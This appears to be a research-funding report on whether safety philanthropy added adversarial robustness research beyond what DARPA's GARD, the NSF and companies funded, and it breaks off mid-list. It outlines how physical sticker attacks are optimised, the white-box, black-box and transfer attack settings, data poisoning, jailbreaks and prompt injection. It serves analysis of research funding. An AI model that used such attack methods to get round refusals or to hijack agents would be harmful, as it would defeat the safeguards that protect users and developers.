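# Counterfactual impact of safety philanthropy on adversarial robustness research

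## Adversarial robustness research and the question of what a grant adds

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to work correctly on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make the model fail. Most of the money for research on it has come from the US government and technology companies. A smaller amount has come from safety philanthropy, meaning private giving intended to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. The size of this giving is easier to establish than its effect on research, because nobody can observe what research would have happened without it.

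### The altered stop sign

The best-known adversarial example is a road sign. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, used it in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to explain why it wanted better defences. DARPA described a self-driving car whose software mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

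The misreading matches one that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) produced with black and white stickers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The researchers tested image classifiers they had built themselves, rather than a self-driving car. The classifier in their main test sorted pictures into 17 common American road signs with 91% accuracy.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers are right. To design the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues kept those numbers fixed and adjusted the picture instead, step by step, until the model gave the answer they wanted, with a penalty on the size of the change. To work on a real sign, the change also had to stay inside patches shaped like graffiti, use colours that a printer can reproduce, and succeed across many photographs taken at different distances and angles. From 15 fixed positions,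 the classifier labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" every time. With a phone camera on a car approaching at up to 20 mph, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames. However, the researchers had full access to the classifier and cropped each picture by hand. When they cropped more or less at random, the success rate fell to about 70%.

Commercial cars have turned out to be harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four commercial vehicle models, using stickers meant to make the car miss a sign. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attacker has to succeed at every moment of the approach. The stop sign example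 shows a real weakness in image classifiers, but it is a poor guide to what happens on the road.

### How the field grew, and who wanted it

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the subject to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a simple learned filter and leave it readable. The subject drew wide attention only after Szegedy and colleagues reported, at the end of 2013, that changes too small for a person to notice could fool the deep neural networks then taking over image recognition. By 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures in two years. A reading list by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) links to a fuller list that had passed 1,000 papers by the page's last update in November 2019. The fuller list stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries, according to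 Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at the university has continued it with an automatic classifier and had added another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. These lists count papers without assessing their quality.

Different groups wanted this work for different reasons. Security researchers had put machine learning into spam and malware filters, where opponents adapt, and worried that the learned component would become the weakest link. The military worried about misidentified targets. In ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek warns that a patch or sticker could lead software to mistake enemies for allies. DARPA's main response was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme on defences launched in 2019. Companies build and sell the vulnerable systems, and some have both paid for robustness research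 and received public money for it. Intel, for example, was the prime contractor for a multimillion-dollar GARD project with the Georgia Institute of Technology. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research across most of the sciences, had a more general interest in how learning systems work and fail.

Safety funders were thinking about AI systems much more powerful than a sign classifier. The main funder, Open Philanthropy, began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. When it funded Aleksander Madry's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Open Philanthropy described adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

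Coefficient Giving generally argues for such grants on the grounds that competition leads companies to underinvest in safety, because the rewards for more capable AI come quickly and go to the companies, while the risks are distant and fall on others. Coefficient Giving (2025) also says that it prefers neglected causes, and it measures neglect by how much *philanthropic* money a cause already attracts. By that definition, adversarial robustness could count as neglected even while DARPA, the NSF and several large companies were all paying for it. But Coefficient Giving also says that money goes further where a cause gets less attention from others, which seems to include governments and companies. The difference between these two standards matters a good deal for adversarial robustness because it has so many other backers.

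### What a research grant buys

A university grant mostly pays people. The principal investigator, usually a professor, holds the grant and runs the laboratory, but the university already pays most of the professor's salary. The grant covers doctoral students' stipends and tuition, postdoctoral researchers' salaries, computing, travel, and perhaps a month or two of the professor's summer pay. The university also takes a share, called overhead or indirect costs, for buildings and administration.

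The same sum buys more research from some funders than from others because funders allow different overhead rates. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* lets a university charge at most 10% of direct costs, so a $110 grant leaves $100 for research. Universities negotiate rates with the federal government, and when GARD began, rates of 50% or more were common at large research universities. At 50%, a $110 federal grant leaves about $73. The gap is somewhat narrower in practice because federal rules exempt tuition and some equipment from the charge.

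Funders also differ in how closely they direct research. DARPA kept tight control in its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, which split 48 months into three phases and set numerical targets for each. One measure was the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers. For images, the target rose from above 0.3 in the first phase to above 0.95 in the last. If an attack lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%, a defence would have to recover more than 24 of the 80 lost percentage points to meet the first target, and more than 76 to meet the last.

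DARPA required the teams building defences to work on both still images and audio or video, regardless of their own interests, and ruled out inventing new attacks. It wanted two evaluations a year, a technical report every quarter, and a financial report and a call with the programme manager every month. It also reserved the right to pay in increments and to treat later phases as options. Teams working on theory had more freedom, since DARPA asked them mainly for publishable papers and measurable progress on at least one of four broad goals. The other teams had some flexibility too, because DARPA promised to weigh their targets against computing cost and the difficulty of the attack.

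An NSF award normally starts with the researcher's own question. Other academics review the proposal, and if it is funded, the researcher reports to the NSF once a year. The researcher can change methods but needs the NSF's approval to change the project's objectives.

A grant from Coefficient Giving is even looser day to day. According to Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, programme officers follow most grants through phone calls and direct requests for information, and the need for written reports varies by type of grant. A grantee who wants to change the budget or make significant changes to the work discusses this with the programme officer. Grants can still carry conditions. For example, the holder of a restricted grant must return any unspent money at the end or ask for more time. But the funder has most of its influence earlier, when it decides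 whom to support and for what.

How tightly a grant specifies the work affects how much anyone can learn afterwards about its impact. If DARPA requires an image researcher to take up audio, and the researcher does, the agency's influence is easy to see. A professor with a loosely defined grant may use it to follow an idea that no government call would have covered, or may carry on exactly as before, and the paperwork can look the same in both cases.

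### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual impact of a grant is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Additionality is a narrower idea, the share of the grant that funds research nobody would otherwise have done.

Suppose a foundation gives a professor $500,000 for robustness research. The professor spends $200,000 on a new student who would otherwise have studied something else. The remaining $300,000 goes to two students who were already working on robustness, and the unrestricted company gift that used to support them now pays for a speech recognition project. An audit would confirm that the whole grant went to robustness, but additionality is only 40%, because total spending on robustness rose by only $200,000. The $300,000 of company money that moved to speech recognition is displacement, which economists also call crowding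 out. If the new student's results later persuade another company to put $100,000 into robustness, that is leverage, or crowding in.

Displacement can also happen outside the laboratory that gets the grant. Reviewers at another agency may pass over a professor who seems to have enough money and fund someone in a different field instead. Researchers' time is also scarce, so a student's move from one robustness group to a better-funded one adds little to the field as a whole.

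The counterfactual also depends on whether the comparison removes one grant or all safety philanthropy. Another safety funder might have replaced a single missing grant, but with no safety philanthropy at all, the professor would have had to turn to the NSF, DARPA or a company. The contribution of safety philanthropy as a whole depends on the second comparison, and adding up estimates for single grants will not necessarily give the same result.

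Showing that grants caused more robustness research does not show that the research reduced severe AI risk, but discussions of these grants often merge the two claims. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that after a decade of work even the field's "toy" problems, such as resisting tiny changes to the pixels of an image, remain largely unsolved. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that researchers have broken more than 50 defences that had appeared at leading conferences. Even if one of those defences would not have been developed without a grant, it may not have protected any system.

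The argument that robustness research bears on severe risk rests mainly on language models. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as instructions for making a weapon, and users get round the refusals with adversarial text known as jailbreaks. Better robustness would make the refusals more dependable. But Rando and colleagues consider this harder than earlier robustness problems, because a "harmful" answer has no formal definition and there is no natural limit on what an attacker can type. Failed defences may still have had some value, since the field learned from them to test its claims more strictly. Budgets and grant records cannot settle how much safer this work has made anyone, but they are evidence about whether the grants caused research, without which the grants could not have reduced risk by that route.

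Even on that narrower matter, a grant can have several effects, sometimes at once. It may have created work that nobody else would have done. Evidence that would suggest this includes a proposal that other funders had turned down, a student who entered the subject because of the grant, or a question that no other group took up in the following years.

A grant may instead have sped up work that would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy gave this reason for reimbursing four researchers $2,351 in technology costs for a study of unforeseen attacks, which it believed would "accelerate progress". An evaluator can estimate the head start by comparing the paper's date with that of the most similar paper by people without the grant. Because the field is so crowded, the head start may often be short.

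The laboratory may instead have done about as much research as before but on different questions. Its papers from before and after the grant would show a change of subject, but not the reason for it. Early proposals and correspondence would be better evidence of the reason, because they can show whether the funder or the investigator first raised the new questions.

The grant may also have paid for work already under way. A preprint older than the grant is strong evidence of this, and a long list of other funders is weaker evidence. In their stop-sign paper, Eykholt and colleagues thank the NSF under five grant numbers, the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations, an industry-backed centre at Berkeley and several others. Losing any one of these funders might have changed nothing, or might have left the project without a student at the wrong moment, and we can't tell which from the list. A funder's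 absence from the list doesn't prove much either, since Coefficient Giving lets grantees decide whether to mention its support in their papers.

Researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to say that the last one mattered, so asking them about its effect is less reliable than comparing researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Economists have used this comparison to study large public funders of science. Safety philanthropy has probably made too few robustness grants for this method, so evidence of this kind has to come from other fields.

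## What DARPA, the NSF and companies have spent

DARPA's spending on GARD is the easiest to trace, because the programme dealt only with adversarial robustness and DARPA listed it separately in its budget documents. NSF awards on robustness are scattered among thousands of others, and companies seldom publish what they spend on it. These sums matter for counterfactual impact because they indicate who else might have paid for a project if a safety funder had turned it down.

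### How to read the federal figures

A federal agency requests money from Congress as part of the president's budget. Congress then appropriates an amount that often differs from the request. The agency then obligates the money, meaning it signs a contract or grant committing funds to a recipient. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2020 began in October 2019.

The amounts requested, enacted and finally recorded can all differ. GARD belonged to Defense Research Sciences, the budget line that pays for DARPA's basic research. DARPA requested $311.5 million for this line for fiscal 2024, according to HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*, a page in a commercial database of government spending. HigherGov later listed the actual amount as $280.5 million, 10% less. The line's fiscal 2023 funding also fell after Congress approved it, from $404.4 million to $377.0 million.

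DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), prepared for Congress, shows that the agency's line for basic research in fiscal 2018 ended up $28.9 million below the president's earlier budget. Congress cut $14.5 million, $11.8 million went to federal small-business programs, and DARPA moved $2.6 million elsewhere.

Budget requests can also be tactical. For fiscal 2023 the Pentagon proposed cutting its basic research funding by 14% while raising DARPA's budget by 6.5%. The Computing Research Association's *Department of Defense FY 2023 Request* (2022) gives the most likely reason for the cuts as budget gamesmanship, in which officials ask for too little where they expect Congress to put money back.

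The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a think tank, tried to add up five years of federal spending on AI research and complained that the government has no standard, timely way of reporting it. Congress also often passes its budgets late and keeps agencies going with stopgap laws, which makes spending harder to track, particularly for single programmes like GARD.

### GARD's budget, year by year

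In its March 2019 budget document, DARPA put GARD at $6.1 million for fiscal 2019 and requested $17.244 million for fiscal 2020. It planned to begin by identifying the causes of vulnerability and finding ways to measure robustness. The increase would pay to develop defences and start on a shared testbed. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports a request of $10 million for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was finishing.

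| Fiscal year | GARD | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.1 million | DARPA's plan for the year then under way |
| 2020 | $17.244 million | Request |
| 2021 to 2023 | Missing | |
| 2024 | $10 million | Request |
| 2025 | $0 | No request, as the programme was ending |

The three missing years cover most of GARD's working life. The known figures add up to $33.3 million. If the programme cost between $10 million and $17.2 million in each missing year, the total would be between $63 million and $85 million. This range is a guess, useful only for a sense of scale. The real total could be higher, because the middle years of a programme are often the most expensive, or lower, because two of the known figures are requests.

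Congress appropriates money for larger budget lines and leaves DARPA to divide it among programmes, so none of the figures in the table is an appropriation for GARD. For fiscal 2019, for example, Congress added $15 million for "Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence" to the group of programmes that included GARD, but DARPA's document does not show whether GARD received any of it.

GARD was an ordinary size for a DARPA programme. The 2020 request for it was 8% of the $220.8 million that DARPA wanted for mathematics and computer science within its basic research line. DARPA asked for a similar amount, $16.8 million, for a programme to give machines common sense, and $27 million for one on modelling human societies. CRA reported that the agency's whole budget was about $3.5 billion in fiscal 2021. DARPA has claimed more than $2 billion of investment in AI since 2018 under a campaign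 called AI Next, and even the top of the guessed range for GARD would be about 4% of that.

In the budget document, DARPA described GARD as an expansion of technical problems met in Lifelong Learning Machines, its earlier programme on systems that keep learning after their initial training. It did not mention safety philanthropy. The omission is only weak evidence against philanthropic influence, since agencies have little reason to credit outsiders when they justify a budget to Congress. But DARPA had its own military reasons for GARD, and the early philanthropic grants seem unlikely to have brought it into the subject.

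### What the money bought

DARPA divided GARD into two technical areas. The first covered theory and defences, and DARPA expected to make several awards in it. The second covered the evaluation of those defences, with a single award. No organisation could hold awards in both areas, so that none would evaluate its own defences.

In its 2019 call for proposals, DARPA asked for general defences and excluded research that dealt only with defences against specific attacks. It also described the problems with adversarial training, the best method then available, in which developers generate adversarial examples while the model is learning and train it to answer them correctly. DARPA thought this promising because it works against any attack that keeps its changes to the input within a set limit. But the training was slow, and it protected the model only against changes measured in the way the developers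 had chosen. A model trained to withstand a slight change to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot, for example with a sticker.

The call also covered attackers with different levels of access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. In a blind or transfer attack, the attacker cannot query the model and must hope that an example that fools another model will also fool this one. DARPA noted that researchers had rarely considered blind attacks. They matter because some defences work only by hiding the model's details, which does not stop an attacker who never needed them.

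DARPA wanted teams to consider poisoning as well, in which the attacker tampers with the training data rather than with the inputs to a finished model. It also asked for physical attacks, such as stickers on signs, and wanted teams to report how much time and computing each method needed. Early work had relied heavily on small image collections, but DARPA asked for tests on datasets the size of ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs. It planned to add images with depth or infrared data in the later phases.

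After 2019, a philanthropic grant for general defences of image classifiers funded a kind of research that DARPA was already funding on a larger scale through GARD, though the grant could still have supported a better idea or a different researcher. GARD teams could work with other kinds of data besides images, audio and video, but DARPA did not require anyone to work on text. Its closest requirement was recognising speech from a limited vocabulary. Grants for the robustness of language models were therefore less likely to duplicate GARD, as were grants for new attacks, which the programme's rules excluded.

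GARD's most visible products are its evaluation tools, which DARPA released for free in December 2021. DARPA credited researchers at the defence contractor Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the government), the University of Chicago and Google Research (DARPA, 2021).

The central tool, Armory, is a virtual testbed. A researcher loads a defence, picks a scenario and runs known attacks against the defence, then changes the scenario to see whether the result holds. Many of Armory's attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that researchers can also use without Armory. APRICOT is a set of images for testing whether printed patches can cause object detectors to make mistakes.

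Google Research contributed a collection of defences already known to be broken. Each represents a common idea, and researchers practise on it by finding out why it fails. Bruce Draper, who was then running GARD, said the purpose was to teach people to avoid common mistakes in evaluation. Many published defences have later failed, so this may have been as useful as another defence, though its value is hard to estimate.

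ART also shows how hard it is to credit one funder with a tool. It began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code. GARD then paid for improvements, including new datasets and evaluation methods. The library would have existed without DARPA, so GARD added only the improvements that IBM and other users would not have made anyway.

DARPA has passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the US military. DefenseScoop reported that Matt Turek of DARPA called the programme's defences "state-of-the-art", but its article includes no results against GARD's numerical targets. The defences may have been the best available and still fallen well short of those targets.

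### How much of GARD reached universities

Records of individual awards show part of the spending. Three research institutions had direct agreements with DARPA, and HigherGov lists how much the agency had obligated to each at the start and by the end of its agreement.

| Recipient | Dates | First obligation | Final obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | January 2020 to May 2024 | $880,000 | $4,859,695 |
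| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | December 2019 to February 2024 | $174,000 | $3,088,765 |
| University of Maryland | December 2019 to May 2024 | $186,000 | $3,077,884 |

The three agreements total $11.0 million, of which DARPA committed only $1.24 million, or 11%, at the outset and added the rest later. HigherGov lists a base period of twelve months, the length of GARD's first phase, for both the University of Southern California and the Toyota institute, a small graduate school of computer science. A professor who hired a doctoral student in early 2020 therefore had guaranteed funding for only a fraction of the student's degree. A long philanthropic grant could have made hiring less risky for such a laboratory, even when DARPA was paying more in total.

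The University of Maryland's $3.08 million agreement lasted four years and five months, according to HigherGov, so it averaged about $700,000 a year. If the university charged 50% for overhead on all of it, roughly $460,000 a year was left for research. Coefficient Giving allows only 10% for overhead, so its grant would have to be about $510,000 a year to leave the same amount.

The $11.0 million excludes some of the money that universities received. The University of Chicago worked on the evaluation tools, and other universities took part as partners of companies. In Georgia Tech's four-year project with Intel, for instance, DARPA's money went to Intel first, so a list of awards to universities will omit Georgia Tech's share. The Toyota institute, in contrast, passed some of its own funds to partners.

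Universities received 18% of DARPA's whole budget, according to the agency's slides from 2020. Their share of GARD was probably higher. The three agreements alone equal 13% to 17% of GARD's guessed total of $63 million to $85 million, before counting Chicago, Georgia Tech or anyone else. GARD was also basic research, which is more often university work than DARPA's other projects, such as prototypes of aircraft and satellites.

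### The National Science Foundation

In 2018 the NSF awarded $10 million over five years to the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, its largest known commitment to adversarial robustness. Pennsylvania State University led the centre, with Stanford, UC Berkeley, UC San Diego, Virginia and Wisconsin as partners. The researchers proposed to study attacks on trained models, attacks on training data, and the misuse of models that generate fake content, so only part of the money went to adversarial examples in the usual sense.

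If the six universities split the NSF's money evenly, each would get about $333,000 a year, less than half of what Maryland received from GARD. But the NSF committed to funding the centre for five years, while DARPA could drop a team after any phase.

The NSF announced the centre as part of a $78.2 million portfolio of new cybersecurity projects. The centre made up 13% of the portfolio, and the rest went to more than 220 other projects on topics such as cryptography, network security and privacy, so not all of the money was robustness funding. Those other projects received about $300,000 each on average. Under the programme's rules at the time, a small project could request up to $500,000 over three years, and a medium one up to $1.2 million over four. An ordinary NSF award would therefore support a student or two, rather than the whole group that a GARD agreement could support.

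The NSF has no budget line for adversarial robustness, so finding a total means searching its award database, and the result depends heavily on the search terms. A search for "adversarial" also returns projects on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images that has little to do with attacks. A search for "robustness" includes projects on statistics, power grids and bridges. A narrow phrase such as "adversarial examples" misses projects that describe the same work as "secure machine learning".

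Even after a careful search, NSF spending on robustness is hard to total. When several universities share a project, the NSF often gives each a separate award with the same title, so a count of awards overstates the number of projects. The NSF pays some awards in yearly instalments, so the amount obligated so far can be lower than the amount it intends to give. A five-year award to a young professor may have robustness as one of four aims, so including the whole award would make the total too high, while excluding it would make the total too low. Open Philanthropy, a safety funder, also helped pay for one NSF programme on safe AI, and a comparison of public and private funding should count that contribution only once.

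The NSF was the most natural alternative for a professor without a philanthropic grant, because it considers proposals on almost any question in computer science. NSF funding makes it more likely that good robustness projects would have found money without philanthropy, but the agency rejects most proposals, so no particular project was certain to be funded.

### Federal money after GARD

The agreements with the three research institutions had all ended by the middle of May 2024. DARPA's next programme on the subject opened ten months later. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited proposals from 12 March to 6 May 2025. SABER is meant to equip a team that will test military AI systems by attacking them (red-teaming). This work is more specific to military use than GARD's theory and general defences were, and a university group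 that had depended on GARD funding could not simply switch to it. Without a figure for SABER's budget, we cannot tell whether DARPA's total spending on robustness rose or fell.

DARPA has also funded some work on language models. It awarded $1.8 million for a joint project between the University of Maryland and New York University to build standard tests (benchmarks) of how robust and accurate these models are (*UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*). The award is large for a university but small compared with GARD.

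A bigger change came with AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the NSF. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability (the study of how models work internally), control (keeping a model from causing harm even if it is trying to) and adversarial robustness. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists the same three subjects and a third partner, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Safety funders had supported all three subjects for years.

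AI Forge is also more loosely structured than GARD was. In a request for information, DARPA described university-led projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. A $3 million project would pay more than four times as much per year as Maryland's GARD agreement did. DARPA drew up the research challenges after a workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the military, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government. According to the NSF, the programme will revise the challenges every six months.

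These terms are better suited to running fast experiments than to training new researchers. A doctorate takes about five years, so a one-year project cannot support a student for the whole degree, and research priorities may change within months. If AI Forge grows large, philanthropic money in the same subjects may be best spent on the slow work it does not cover.

AI Forge's spending so far is unclear. An undated page, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Universities must first join a forum and then wait for calls for proposals sent to its members, so many of those listed want funding but may not have received any.

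DARPA's wider budget line for basic research fell 38%, from $449.3 million in fiscal 2021 to $280.5 million in 2024. Congress set it at $293.1 million for 2025. HigherGov lists a request of zero for 2026 without giving a reason. Its description of the line still includes AI Forge, so the zero may reflect a change in how the Pentagon arranges its budget, and it is not good evidence of a cut.

For fiscal 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Congress appropriated about $8.75 billion in January 2026. The proposed cut may still have done some damage, because universities decide how many doctoral students to admit long before Congress settles a budget. It is unknown how much of this affected robustness research, since the NSF divides its money among subjects only later.

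In 2021 GARD was supporting several university groups at once. By 2025 GARD was over, AI Forge had barely begun and the NSF's future was in doubt. If public money for open university research on robustness really was scarcer in 2025, a safety grant made that year was more likely than one made in 2021 to pay for work that would not otherwise have happened. This is a reasonable guess, because the budgets for SABER and for NSF awards are missing.

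### Companies

Company funding takes several forms and is the hardest to count. The simplest form is a gift to a professor's laboratory, usually without deliverables. No public register lists these gifts. They show up mainly in the acknowledgements of papers, which name the company but hardly ever the amount. Unrestricted gifts are also the funding that a robustness grant is most likely to displace.

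Joint institutes publish larger totals, but these reveal less about spending on robustness. IBM pledged $240 million over ten years to the AI laboratory it set up with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017. That is about three times the top of the guessed range for GARD, but it covers all of AI, from computer chips to medicine, and the partners did not announce a separate sum for robustness. A 5% share would be $12 million, more than the NSF's centre received, while a 1% share would be $2.4 million, less than a single GARD agreement.

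Companies also give away software and computing time. IBM released ART in 2018, and Google supplied the broken defences for GARD. The cost of such tools is mostly engineers' time, and in these cases DARPA paid for some of it. According to DefenseScoop, Turek said at a public event that Google researchers had also worked with GARD teams on new algorithms. Counting the full value of the tools as company spending and the full GARD budget as public spending would count some work twice. Companies usually value free computing time at the price they charge customers, which is higher than what it costs them.

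The largest sums are probably what companies spend on their own staff. Companies report their research and development spending as a whole, with no separate figure for robustness. If a company had 20 people working on defences against jailbreaks, at $500,000 a year each for pay and computing, it would spend $10 million a year, as much as the NSF gave its centre over five years.

For language models, it is unclear what to count as spending on robustness. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate filters over what users type and what the model answers, and pays people to look for ways around both. All of this improves robustness, but much of it is also routine product maintenance that produces no papers or other knowledge that people outside the company can use. Counting only published research would give a much smaller total than counting everything.

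The government's plans suggest that officials regard company work as substantial but incomplete. In its report on AI Forge, DARPA (2026) promises to complement commercial efforts "rather than duplicating" them by concentrating on long-term research for national security. It wants to reduce the risk of this research until AI companies have good reason to invest in it themselves, which grantmakers would call leverage. NSF's *AI Forge* presents the programme as a way to bring government, universities and industry together around basic research.

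DARPA's reasoning is close to Coefficient Giving's argument that companies underinvest in safety, but it concerns long-term research. If companies do underinvest in long-term research, their heavy spending on jailbreaks is weak evidence that a philanthropic grant for theory was redundant, and stronger evidence that a grant for testing the same chatbots against the same attacks was.

Companies also do not publish all of their research. A company may solve a problem in its own product and keep the method secret, either to protect its lead or to avoid helping attackers. If a university group later solves the same problem with a grant, that adds nothing to the company's defences. But everyone without the company's method, including smaller developers and other researchers, may have a solution only because of the grant.

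## What safety funders have spent, and how the sums compare

Almost all the known philanthropic grants for adversarial robustness came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on AI safety at about $400 million, nearly three quarters of the total for the funders it covers. These figures are rough and include some money twice when one funder gives to another. Robustness has received only a small part of this money.

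### Open Philanthropy's grants to universities

Open Philanthropy made at least 15 university grants for adversarial robustness or closely related work on machine learning security, and usually announced each in a sentence or two. Its *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research*, for example, gives little more than the grant's amount, length and purpose and the researcher's name. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also publishes descriptions of the grants, and its *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* includes the month of the award.

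| University | Researcher | Date | Length | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Aleksander Madry | – | 3 years | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | – | 3 years | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Tübingen | Wieland Brendel | – | 3 years | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Tübingen | Matthias Bethge | – | – | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Aditi Raghunathan | After August 2021 | 3 years | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
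| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | – | 3 years | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | David Wagner | – | 3 years | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | Dawn Song | – | 3 years | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | – | 3 years | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| Southern California | Robin Jia | August 2021 | 3 years | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Tübingen | Matthias Hein | – | 3 years | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
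| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | January 2021 | 3 years | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | After January 2021 | – | $114,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr | – | – | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | Aditi Raghunathan | August 2021 | – | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |
| **Total** | | | | **$6,175,856** | |

A dash marks a missing date or length. The median grant was $330,000, or $110,000 a year over three years. Madry's grant was more than four times the median and accounts for 23% of the total. Tübingen, in Germany, received slightly more than MIT, but in three separate grants. All the known dates are in 2021 or later, after DARPA had signed its first GARD agreements with universities.

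Three larger grants covered robustness along with other subjects. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $1,337,600 over four years from July 2017 for Percy Liang's research, and later renewed its support with $1.5 million over three years. Adversarial attacks were one of four topics on Liang's initial list. The others were checking that machine learning software does what its designers intended, building models that recognise their own uncertainty, and using ordinary language to tell a system what to aim for.

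The third grant was $1,111,000 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy said it would fund students to work on robustness, how machines might learn human values, and other areas of machine learning. Longterm Wiki's grant database entry, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, dates it to December 2019. Open Philanthropy did not divide any of the three grants by subject. The university total is $6.2 million without them and $10.1 million with all three.

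The sums were much smaller outside universities. Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning to classify known attacks and analyse the risks in how learning systems are built. Open Philanthropy also paid Andrew Lohn $15,000 to write a paper on robustness in systems whose failure could endanger people.

Liang had also received an earlier grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* lists the grant as $255,160, about 4% of the $6.5 million that the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded to 37 researchers.

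### Open Philanthropy's reasons

In 12 of the 15 announcements, Open Philanthropy said in nearly the same words that it was funding research on robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It did not explain how the research would improve safety. Five of the grants, worth $2.2 million, were for what it called early-career research, and a sixth paid for Raghunathan's postdoctoral work at Berkeley before she became a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

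Open Philanthropy gave fuller reasons for its $100,000 gift to Stanford. It considered Florian Tramèr, then a doctoral student, a very strong researcher, and it expected excellent work on machine learning security to matter for AI safety. It also hoped that more money would give the field a "small nudge" in a good direction. Tramèr went on to lead projects at ETH Zurich, where Open Philanthropy funded his work again. Good Ventures' *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark* records $130,000 in September 2024 for testing whether AI agents can break published defences. Good Ventures lists another $20,000 for generating prompt injection attacks, which place instructions meant to hijack an AI agent in text it reads. Tramèr's career is the kind of result a funder hoping to build a field would want, though a student that strong may well have had the same career without the gift.

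The stated goals of the 2017 grant to Liang were to bring younger researchers into the subject, make technical progress, and establish AI safety as a field. Open Philanthropy expected it to support about three graduate students and about 20% of Liang's research time. Open Philanthropy had asked Liang to describe the problems he already planned to work on, so the grant probably increased the amount of work more than it changed the subject. They disagreed about which problems were most promising, but Open Philanthropy chose to leave the agenda open and discuss the disagreements over time, partly because Liang had changed its programme officer's mind before.

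None of the 15 announcements includes an estimate of what the researcher would have done without the grant. Open Philanthropy had published this kind of reasoning in 2015, when it added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's programme. The only other donor was Elon Musk, whose contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. His money also had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, which made it hard to fund shorter projects without leaving some of it unspent. Open Philanthropy's staff read applications and attended the panel meeting, and it concluded that *that programme* was very unlikely to have funded the extra projects without its grant.

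Open Philanthropy thought that some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. How much its funding added depends on whether that doubt was correct. Open Philanthropy did not consider it a major concern that some projects might have been funded anyway, because it also wanted the first formal grant competition in AI safety to succeed and did not want to discourage good applicants.

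Open Philanthropy may have kept asking the question after it stopped publishing the answers. University staff reviewed at least eight of the 15 announcements before publication, so writing that the professor could easily have raised the money elsewhere would have been awkward.

### Grants since 2025

In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the funder planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on technical safety research in 21 areas. Five of these areas formed a group called adversarial machine learning:

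- jailbreaks, and ordinary inputs that lead a model to pursue goals its developers tried to prevent
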